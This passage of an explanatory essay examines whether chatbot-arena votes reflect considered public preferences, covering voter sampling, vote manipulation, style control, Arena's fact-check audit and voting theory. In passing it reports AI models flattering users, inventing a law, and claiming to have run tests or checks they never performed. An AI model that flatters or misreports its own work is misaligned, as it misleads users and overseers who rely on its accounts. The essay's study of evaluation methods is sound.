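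People within every country differed widely. Most were near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly toward each combination of values. A national average would therefore hide most of the disagreement, even in a perfect sample. But the researchers designed the answers to bring out differences in values, so people probably disagreed more than they would over two ordinary chatbot answers.

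They then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned toward secular reasoning and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. An AI judge classified the answers, and it was 80% to 91% accurate on examples the researchers had labeled. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four answers in a set leaned toward tradition, or toward economic and physical security.

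Better recruitment of voters cannot solve the problem that arises when neither model gives a voter the kind of answer she wants. For example, someone might tell a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss and would like an answer that draws on her faith. If both models give her secular advice, her vote records which advice she disliked less, but not that she wanted a faith-based answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that a simple remedy is to ask one model for four answers that represent diverse values. They trained models separately on these answers and on ordinary answers from 21 models, using an AI judge to pick the answers that fitted a given set of values. Models trained on the ordinary answers beat their original versions at expressing those values only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models trained on the varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Meta used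 the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

### Careless and dishonest votes

The discussion so far has assumed that voters are sincere, but some visitors click on anything to get back to their chat, and a few may want to help a particular company. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) tested how much such votes could matter. They took 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, treated them as correct, replaced some with random choices, and tracked three models in a ranking of 64.

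When 1% of the votes were random, none of the three models moved more than two places. When 10% were random, one model rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move. Dishonest votes did more damage. When 10% of the votes were cast deliberately to favor one model, that model rose at least four places.

Careless and dishonest votes affect a large site differently. If a tenth of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%. Every lead shrinks a little, but with enough votes the order should mostly stay the same. The five-place moves in the test were probably due in large part to the small dataset, in which all three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles. Dishonest votes all push in the same direction, so a larger total does not cancel them out. In Meng's terms, they create a correlation between voting and preferring a particular model.

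Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many Arena votes are careless, because nobody had studied how ordinary visitors behave. In 2024, Arena's defenses included software to block bots, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, and checks for voters whose choices looked abnormal.

Such checks can also exclude honest people. 3D Arena flagged 31 accounts whose choices differed sharply from the majority's, some of which may have belonged to people with unusual taste. To see how well disagreement identifies bad voters, Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time. None of their 20 agreement scores exceeded 28, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. An arena that removed everyone who disagreed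 this much would also lose many careful voters.

### Reweighting and lotteries

An arena with demographic data on its voters could correct for some of the imbalance. In the earlier example of the two answers about abortion, 80% of visitors but only half of adults are under 40. The arena could count each younger visitor as 0.625 of a vote and each older visitor as 2.5 votes, so that both groups had half the total weight. Support for the answer that takes a side would then fall from the misleading 64% to the correct 47.5%. The weighting would reduce precision, since 10,000 votes weighted this way give an estimate about as precise as 6,400 unweighted ones.

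Weighting votes by age works only if the older people who visit the site have the same tastes as the older people who don't. A 70-year-old who compares chatbots for fun may have more in common with a 25-year-old programmer than with other people her age. Weighting would then count her vote more heavily to represent people who disagree with her. The larger Indian vaccination survey had an average error of 37% even after weighting, so arena operators should not expect too much from the technique.

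*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses a lottery to pick a panel of 145 from the 1,394 usable raters in the PRISM data. Quotas make the panel resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Within those quotas, the lottery makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Without this step, people from rare groups might have almost no chance of being picked.

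The paper tests two ways to use the lottery. A "hard panel" trains the model only on the choices of the 145 people selected. A "soft panel" keeps everyone but weights each person by their chance of selection:

training loss = (1/k) × Σ π_i × L_i

Here k is the panel size, π_i is person i's chance of selection, and L_i is the average loss over that person's comparisons, where a lower loss means the model fits the person's choices better. Because the formula averages each person's losses first, someone who made 100 comparisons has no more influence than someone with the same chance of selection who made ten. An arena could use this averaging to solve its problem with heavy voters, even without the lottery.

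The researchers trained small Llama models on each version of the data. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed a 75-clause set of principles for AI, which a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. For the largest model, training on the hard panel beat training on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons, even though it used only a tenth of the data. Training on the soft panel beat training on the full pool in 52.0%.

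The gap between those two results is puzzling because the paper proves that the soft panel's training loss equals the hard panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If better representation were the whole explanation, the two methods should do about equally well. The researchers drew only one panel for their main experiments, so it may have been a lucky draw. The hard panel also trained on the same few examples many more times, although it stayed ahead when the researchers shortened its training. The soft panel's two-point gain is probably the safer estimate of the effect of demographic balance here.

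The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. A British retiree could take the place of an American one with the same age, religion and education, though the two may hold quite different views on guns or health care. The researchers accepted this because PRISM had too few Americans to fill the quotas, and 145 was already the largest panel the full pool allowed. The lottery also drew only from people who had volunteered.

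The paper itself warns that "demographic representativeness is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy". People who fill the same quota can hold quite different values, and a panel that matches the census may still leave out important viewpoints. The method also needs personal information about every rater, which creates a privacy risk. An arena using it would have to persuade visitors to disclose their religion and marital status before voting.

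### Is it enough to represent people who use AI?

A defender of arenas could reply that all these comparisons use the wrong population. A bus company can reasonably survey its passengers without including people who drive. Similarly, AI users have experience with chatbots and are affected by their answers. On this view, the relevant public is what the sortition paper calls "the population the system is meant to serve", and an arena's visitors are at least drawn from it.

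This is a good argument for questions of style, but it doesn't establish that Arena's visitors resemble other AI users. Someone who visits a site to compare two unnamed models is probably more interested in AI than someone who opens a chatbot to plan dinner. The topics also suggest a difference. About a quarter of LMArena's newer prompts involved coding. When HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical assistance, and health was the most common subject. The two projects classified prompts differently, and people whom Prolific pays to chat may not bring their work with them, so neither set of topics reliably reflects ordinary use. A developer that wants to represent its users would do better to survey a random sample of them.

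Today's models also influence who uses them. If chatbots suit young programmers, more of them will use chatbots and vote, which gives developers even more reason to please them. Petrova and colleagues worry that models tuned on feedback from a narrow, tech-savvy group could exclude everyone else in this way. The votes would miss people who would use chatbots if the models suited them better.

Some people are affected by a model without using it. When the visitor in the first example chose between two letters about her broken boiler, her landlord was the one who would have to read the letter. It is reasonable that only she had a vote on a single letter. But a model trained on millions of such votes learns what senders like, and recipients have no say in whether it is fair or honest with them. This matters more when the sender is an employer rejecting an applicant or an insurer refusing a claim.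 Opening the website to everyone does not solve the problem, because the applicant has no reason to visit it and may not know that a model wrote the letter. The organizers would have to find recipients and ask them about the letters they receive.

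## Whether a vote records a first reaction or a considered judgment

Better recruitment would not turn votes into considered judgments, because an arena shows a voter two answers but usually nothing to check them against.

Suppose the visitor with the broken boiler gets two letters, one short and plain, the other longer and warmer. The longer one cites a law that requires landlords to restore heating within 24 hours. She votes for it and sends it. A week later the landlord replies that no such law exists. By then, her vote has entered the ranking as a win for the model that invented the law.

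### What a voter can see

When she voted, the visitor could judge the letters' tone, length and layout, and how well each one fitted her situation. She was the best judge of fit, because nobody else knew what she wanted to say to her landlord. She could have caught the false legal claim only by looking it up, and she had no way to know how the landlord would react.

How much a voter can check depends on the request. Someone who asks for a limerick can see everything that matters by reading it, and a programmer can run both pieces of code before voting, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together can check very little.

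Voters can see an answer's tone, and their votes differ widely with it. Arena used an AI model to label the tone of answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers, which the labeling instructions describe as calm, factual and objective, lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The analysis is observational, so models with a cheerful tone may also have written better answers. A person may want warmth, but warmth can also be flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

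Other influences on votes have nothing to do with quality. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers. Arena added terms to its formula to remove both effects. The preference for the left side is the clearest case of a reflex, since nobody would defend it as a reason for choosing an answer.

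Some people also vote before they could have read what they are judging. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked people at a research conference and online to compare the chatbots blindly. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. Together with other filters for noisy votes, this check removed 394 of 1,685 votes (23%) in the first round and 125 of 1,444 (9%) in the second.

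The same voters did well on a test of attention. The researchers added battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters in the first round passed 100 of 102. Most of them were evidently reading the answers, but an off-topic answer is far easier to spot than a wrong date.

Evaluators can also penalize small visible faults more than serious hidden ones. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring several qualities separately improved AI judges' evaluations, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. Asking people to consider accuracy may help little if they cannot check it.

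### Separating style from substance

Arena's first remedy was style control, a statistical method that estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced it in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4)))

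Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: their length, or their number of lists, headers or bold passages. For length, the difference is divided by the sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The result is then put on a common scale, where 1 means one standard deviation. Each coefficient γ is estimated from the votes at the same time as the models' scores.

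The table compares the estimates Huang and colleagues made in October 2026 with those in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
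| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

With a coefficient of 0.249, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time when the two models are equally good. That advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, almost the entire spread of its top 50 models in May 2026. The second-round estimate of 0.394 corresponds to 68 points.

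The newer estimates rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes, and they are inconsistent, with bold text seeming to matter in the first round but not in the second. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so a small sample cannot easily show which feature voters responded to. LMSYS had a similar difficulty. Its coefficient for lists was 0.111 when it left length out of the formula and 0.031 when it included length.

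In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Style control can change a ranking substantially. In 2024, it moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In RSI Arena, it shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten trained models from 365 points to 208. It also erased the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's own version of the model had held over the best of the ten.

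An answer can be longer because it contains more of what the user needs. In the first round, a fifth of the answers from the lowest-rated model had fewer than 150 characters, and voters could reasonably prefer a fuller answer. LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality may go together, and said it hoped to run randomized trials. Such a trial could isolate the effect of length by showing different voters the same answer with and without padding.

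Until then, what to remove is partly a matter of opinion. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that also corrects for loading time, although many users would call speed a real advantage. Arena made style control the default in its main ranking in May 2025. Three months later, it switched its search ranking back to the ordinary formula because style affected votes differently there.

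Arena also argued in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," because a chatbot has to communicate well with people. This argument is sound, since a correct explanation in one dense block may not help a reader understand, and a tenant who needs a polite letter is asking for style. Arena thinks the deeper worry is that good presentation will hide errors, and that the best response is to look for the errors directly.

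### What Arena found when it checked the facts

Arena published the results of such a check in July 2026. It drew battles at random and used software to break each answer into single claims. It kept only claims that were objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as the US president's age but not whether he is doing a good job. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated these estimates with a dataset of claims with verified labels.

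The audit covered more than 2 million claims. Over 1.3 million came from about 130,000 text battles, and over 700,000 from about 40,000 battles between models that could search the web. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. The agents judged 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims to be true.

Even at those percentages, voters routinely judge answers that contain false claims, because each answer makes many claims. Answers averaged five claims each in text battles and nearly ten in search battles. That works out to about 1.3 false claims per text battle and about two per search battle, though the errors are probably concentrated in some battles and absent from others.

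Arena then compared how much voters liked each model with how accurate it was. It found a weak positive correlation and called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning that neither predicts the other well. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models held steady or rose, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

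Nearly every company's newer models did better with voters than its older ones, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more accurate. The most accurate Gemini models were still from the older 2.5 series. A developer that looked only at votes would have seen progress even where accuracy had not improved.

Accuracy was lowest on legal and government questions. Voters may struggle to spot mistakes in these areas if most of them are laypeople, as they are in Scale AI's arena.

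Voters may still care about truth despite these results. The correlation compares whole models, and leading models may be similar enough in accuracy that other qualities decide most battles. Voters might still reject an answer that is badly wrong. The audit also gives every claim the same weight, so a mistaken founding date for a minor company counts as much as a mistaken dose. AI agents checked the claims, so some of the reported errors may be the agents' own mistakes.

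The audit misses other errors. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it ran all the tests and they passed, when it ran none. No website can confirm or refute that claim. In October 2026, Arena reported that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks they never performed. A voter who sees only the finished work would usually miss these false claims too.

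### How much should accuracy count?

Arena used the audit to build an optional ranking that combines votes with accuracy. Instead of fitting the scores to the votes alone, the new ranking minimizes a mixture of two losses:

total loss = (1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

Here w is the weight on accuracy, which Arena sets at 25%, and a small extra penalty (left out here) keeps the scores from becoming extreme. L_votes measures how badly the scores fit the votes. L_facts has the same form, but the facts decide who won each battle:

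factual result for A = 1/(1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B)/τ))

Here t_A and t_B are the average probabilities that the claims in answers A and B are true. The constant τ controls how much a gap between these averages affects the result, and Arena chose it so that factual results vary as much as votes do. If τ were 0.1, an answer with an average of 0.95 would get 0.82 of a win against one with 0.80.

An answer that makes no checkable claims ties on factual accuracy with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the vote counts. A model could therefore protect its factual score by being vague, and Arena relies on voters to vote against vague answers.

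The weight given to the facts can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A wins 60% of the votes against model B but averages only 36% on the facts. With just these two models, the best-fitting win rate is the weighted average of the two figures. Votes alone put A ahead by 70 rating points. If the facts get a weight of 25%, A's win rate is 54% and its lead is 28 points. At 50%, its win rate is 48% and it trails by 14 points. The order changes at a weight of about 42%.

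Arena says it chose 25% because this keeps inaccurate models from the top while respecting what people prefer. It also warns that its fact-checking is "very pedantic", and points out that a detailed answer that is 90% true may be more useful than a brief one that is entirely true, except when the stakes are very high.

Data can't show that 25% is the correct weight, because the choice depends on how much error people should accept in exchange for a more helpful answer. Someone checking a drug dose would accept less error than someone planning a picnic, but Arena has set one weight for everybody. Users can switch the correction on or off, but they can't change the weight. To Arena's credit, it has published the method and shown how models' scores move at other weights. But the correction was off by default at launch, and Arena's changelog lists no change to that through late October, so people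 who looked only at the standard ranking would have seen votes adjusted for style but not for factual accuracy.

### What philosophers mean by a considered judgment

Corrections like these assume that a person's first choice can differ from what she really thinks or wants. Philosophers have explained that difference in several ways.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes considered judgments as moral judgments people make when their sense of justice is likely to work well. He sets aside judgments people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the result. People then compare the remaining judgments with general principles and revise one or the other until they fit together, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium.

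Rawls was writing about justice, so his test is of little use for deciding which letter to a landlord is more charming. It applies much better to the two answers about abortion. A visitor who votes against an answer because it has just made her angry has not yet made a considered judgment about how a chatbot should treat the subject. She may reach the same view after thinking it over, but a developer can't learn from the vote whether she would.

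In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show through their behavior, including those based on mistakes, from their true preferences. A person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a state of mind suited to choosing well. The tenant's vote showed a preference for the letter with the invented law. If she wanted a letter that would get her boiler repaired, her true preference may have been for the other one.

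*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, enough self-control and a richer set of options. By that standard, the person who wanted comfort from her faith and got two secular answers could not express a considered preference, however long she thought about them.

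Algorithms trained on behavior raise the same difficulty. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary "smart" pantry that records what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner cannot resist Doritos when they are in front of her, so she has always bought small bags. The pantry records that she finishes each bag quickly and orders bigger ones. It predicts her eating very accurately, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

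Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work backward from behavior to a state of mind that the data do not record. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew can convert an echo's return time into a distance only if they know how sound travels through water. A developer needs a theory of how people come to click to infer what they want from their clicks, and collecting more clicks does not remove that need. Meng's identity similarly shows that more data does not by itself correct self-selection, but the inversion problem would remain even if everyone in the world voted.

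The main real-world example is an audit of Facebook's News Feed, which ranked posts by friends of a different race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts. When asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The News Feed algorithm had apparently learned from quick reactions that users did not endorse.

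An Arena vote is more deliberate than a click on a news feed, because the voter compares two answers and is asked directly which is better. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. That criticism also applies to votes, though with less force. *Aggregation*, the Stanford textbook chapter, warns that tiredness, mood and earlier examples can all affect the feedback people give on AI answers, and that some people answer strategically. It suggests asking people how confident they are.

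However, the tenant could have thought about the two letters all evening and still believed in the invented law. Someone would have had to tell her that it didn't exist, because extra time can help a voter correct a hasty judgment but can't supply a fact the voter lacks.

### Is it paternalistic to correct people's votes?

A critic can object that favoring considered judgments over first reactions lets experts overrule people in the name of what they "really" want. On this view, if a voter likes the friendly answer, neither Arena nor a philosopher has the standing to tell her that she doesn't.

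The objection has limited force against Rawls, because he asks people to revise their own judgments. But an arena operator still has to decide which circumstances distort a voter's judgment. Anger can cloud a person's view, but it can also be a fitting response to an insulting or unfair answer. An operator who discards angry votes may exclude the people with the best reason to complain. Rules that don't depend on what the voter chose are safer. Huang and colleagues' reading-time check is one such rule, because it discards hasty votes whichever model won.

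Harsanyi's account is easy to defend where it corrects a mistake about facts, because telling the tenant that the law doesn't exist helps her get what she was already trying to get. Its demand for careful reasoning is harder to defend. Nobody can observe what a perfectly careful version of the tenant would choose, so a developer can attribute almost any preference to her. She may also know that the plainer letter is more accurate and still want the warm one, which is not an error, because she has to keep dealing with this landlord.

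The objection is most serious for the inversion problem, because there an algorithm acts on its designers' theory of what someone wants. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and note that a recommender system designed to broaden people's interests would have to give them things they appear not to want. An automated pantry that wouldn't order Doritos would be insufferable to an owner who simply enjoys them. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, so a regular user's quick sense that an answer is condescending may be right.

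Leaving the votes alone is not neutral either. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma in which doing nothing respects people's choices but leaves their mistakes in place, while nudging people toward a better choice requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. The paper proposes algorithms that act as thought partners and help each person get closer to her own reflective equilibrium.

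The least paternalistic correction would be for the arena to tell the voter which claims in the two answers were false and ask whether she wants to change her vote. If she sticks with the friendlier answer, her vote stands and carries more authority than before, because she made the choice knowing the facts. Arena's composite score instead leaves her vote as it was and outweighs it with a second signal, without finding out whether she would have changed it.

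An arena may not need to ask every voter again, which would be slow and annoying. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small group carefully and using the results to interpret a much larger body of behavior. If voters who were asked again often stopped preferring answers with false legal claims but rarely changed their minds about poems, the arena's operators would know which rankings to distrust.

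### Do people change their minds later?

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting people's opinions of AI answers more than once. They took measurements in a first trial, in which eight people used their browser extension, BITE, for two weeks with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

After a conversation on one of nine practical topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, the extension prompted the user to rate the answer on a five-point scale for qualities including relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. It then monitored the user's Gmail account for an email that was on the same topic and shared many words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about where to travel. When it found a match, it showed the user the old conversation and prompted them for new ratings.

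The extension captured 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. When a rating changed, it usually fell. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, accuracy fell in 20 and rose in 3, and clarity fell in 29 and never rose. Relevance changed most often, falling in 36 cases and rising in 18.

Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = .045). The evidence is weaker than the counts suggest because a few people supplied all the ratings. Clarity had 29 falls and no rises, yet its p-value was .068, which makes sense only if the test treated each person, not each rating, as one observation. The researchers tested five qualities, and if none had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below .05.

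The participants' explanations suggest why some of their judgments changed. A realtor had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to her colleagues, one of whom told her that the policy had been repealed. Another participant followed a recipe that had looked fine and found parts of it so confusing that she turned to YouTube. The repeated questions also made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her. Judgments sometimes became more favorable, as when a teaching assistant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

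The trial cannot show that acting on an answer caused people to think less of it. A matching email doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, and 69% of the captured conversations were about homework. All eight participants were under 35, and most were students. The trial had no comparison group that gave second ratings without a prompting event. Being asked to reconsider may itself make people more critical, and ratings that start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise.

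Participants in the trial also rated one answer at a time, so it doesn't show whether reconsidering changes how models compare with each other, which matters most for an arena. If people later lower their ratings of every answer by the same amount, the order of the models stays the same, so a ranking is wrong only if ratings fall more for some models than for others.

Suppose model A wins 60% of first votes against model B. A week later, the site asks everyone again, and 15% of each side switch. A's share becomes 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15, or 57%, so it stays ahead. But if A wins partly by sounding sure of things that are false, perhaps 25% of its supporters switch and only 10% of B's do. A's share is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 49%, and B takes the lead. An arena could measure how often each side switches by re-asking a random sample of its voters.

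Arena also looks beyond the first vote in its ranking of AI agents, which since June 2026 has drawn on what users do as they work, such as whether they download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or try again. These signals appear later than a first impression and are harder to influence with a pleasant tone. But they are still behavior, so the inversion problem applies to them too. Someone may download a file and never open it, or give up without complaining.

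Later opinions have their own weaknesses. People who reply to a follow-up question may differ from those who ignore it, and they may judge an answer by its outcome, even when luck played a large part. For example, a tenant whose landlord ignores an excellent letter may blame the letter.

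## Whether many votes add up to one collective preference

An arena would still need to aggregate votes fairly even if everyone a model affects took part, each person counted equally, and all of them checked the facts before voting. The operator would still have to turn millions of separate choices into a single ranking.

### When majorities go in circles

Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also found that a group of sensible people can have preferences that make no sense as a whole. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with three voters and three colors, and the same pattern can arise with three AI models:

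| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Bob | C | A | B |
| Carla | B | C | A |

Suppose Ana and Bob prefer model A to model B, Ana and Carla prefer B to C, and Bob and Carla prefer C to A. Whichever model the arena ranks first, two of the three voters prefer a different one, a situation called a Condorcet cycle. Bradley–Terry can only give all three models the same score here, so it predicts that each model has a 50% chance of winning any battle, even though the voters split two to one on every pair.

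*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings are random, a cycle somewhere among the options becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. With three voters and three options, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. If there are 300 options, split into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. A chatbot can write far more than 300 answers to one prompt. But real preferences are not random. Most people prefer working code to code that crashes, for example, so cycles should be much rarer in practice. A cycle among the worst answers also does no harm.

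*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) found cyclic patterns in 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. These are loops of results that no single set of scores can fit, though they aren't necessarily full majority cycles like the one above. The paper warns that pooling votes from different people and prompts can itself create such patterns.

Arrow's theorem explains why no counting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Arrow wanted a rule to work whatever rankings people submit, and to put A above B whenever everyone does. He also wanted the order of A and B to depend only on how people rank those two. Only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls this result "startling".

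The usual way to avoid this problem, as Conitzer and colleagues explain, is to let opinions of C affect the order of A and B. Arena's ranking does this, because a model's score depends on its results against every other model. The theorem also applies to elections, so it is not an objection to arenas in particular.

### An old voting rule inside a statistical model

Arena's founders chose the Bradley–Terry model as a statistical tool, but it behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. The Borda count gives each option points for its place on every ballot. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. An option's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals it beats there, so ranking options by Borda count is the same as ranking them by average win rate.

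Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank options by their Borda counts, or average win rates, as long as every pair meets equally often. The fitted scores make each model's predicted number of wins match its actual number. A model with a higher score has better predicted odds against every rival, so it must also have the higher average win rate.

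The Borda count can overrule a majority. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, with the colors again changed to models, two voters rank the models A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. Three of the five voters put B first, so B beats each rival by three votes to two. But A wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for B and 2 for C. If each voter judged every pair, a Bradley–Terry fit would put A about 53 points ahead of B on Arena's scale and predict that A beats B 58% of the time, although only 40% of the voters prefer A to B.

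Without C, B would win. All five voters rank C directly below A, as they might rank a slightly worse version of the same model. The company that makes A could therefore take first place by also entering C. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work from 2025 showing that reweighting the votes suitably can protect Bradley–Terry scores against such clones.

A supporter of Borda can reply that A is the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank B last. Borda and Condorcet started this argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* finds good arguments on both sides. The difficulty for an arena is that most visitors don't know their votes go into a Borda-like count, and nobody asked them whether they would prefer majority rule.

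Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the three supporters of B had pretended to like A least, B would have won with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for A. This is hard to do in an arena that hides the models' names, but easier for paid annotators who know what kind of answer they want a chatbot to give.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines this way of scoring against two axioms, or basic conditions of fairness. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one option to another, the final ranking places it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking. A leaderboard that gives each model its own score satisfies the Pareto axiom but not the majority one. In the example with five voters,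 the majority's ranking is B, A, C, but the Bradley–Terry ranking is A, B, C.

Reward models can do worse, because they calculate each grade from features of the answer. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple version, in which the grade is a weighted sum of features, can violate both axioms. All answers share the same weights, so changing the weights to fit many comparisons better may also reverse two answers that everybody ranked in the same order. Real reward models learn their own features and are more flexible, which may make such reversals less common.

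The researchers also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It favors options that beat the most rivals by majority vote, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method for training reward models that produces fewer axiom violations than Bradley–Terry but doesn't eliminate them.

### Mild and strong objections

Giving each model one score treats every vote as a noisy reading of a quality that is the same for everyone. If model A beats model B 60% of the time, A leads by about 70 points. This is a fair summary if every voter slightly prefers A and picks it six times out of ten. But A would have the same lead if 60% of voters always preferred it and 40% always preferred B, whether that 40% found A a little too chatty or completely useless.

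Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Developers who train the chatbot on users' votes will get one that seldom mentions the grant. Most users will save a few seconds of reading, but low-income students may lose their chance to afford college.

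Suppose that 80% of the students lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 50 units. Mentioning it then helps students by 9.2 units on average. But the answer that leaves it out wins 80% of the votes and leads by 241 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the option with the highest average benefit, because the same votes are compatible with many different strengths of feeling. They also found that Bradley–Terry scores do rank options by average benefit if people's tastes vary around the average in the same way for every option. This condition may roughly hold for chatbots that differ mainly in competence, but it does not hold for the grant, which matters enormously to a few students and very little to the rest.

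Ignoring intensity can also be a deliberate choice. Elections give each person one vote regardless of how strongly they feel, and many people consider that fair. If an arena asked voters how strongly they felt, some would exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting votes equally limits the influence of a loud minority, but the totals then don't show when a minority has a great deal at stake.

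The researchers tested a related problem on HH, Anthropic's dataset of human choices. Some of its annotators had picked the more helpful answer, and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the harmlessness choices scored a harmful answer above a safe one for only 3.7% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When the researchers pooled both sets of choices without marking which question each annotator had answered, the figure was 25.1%.

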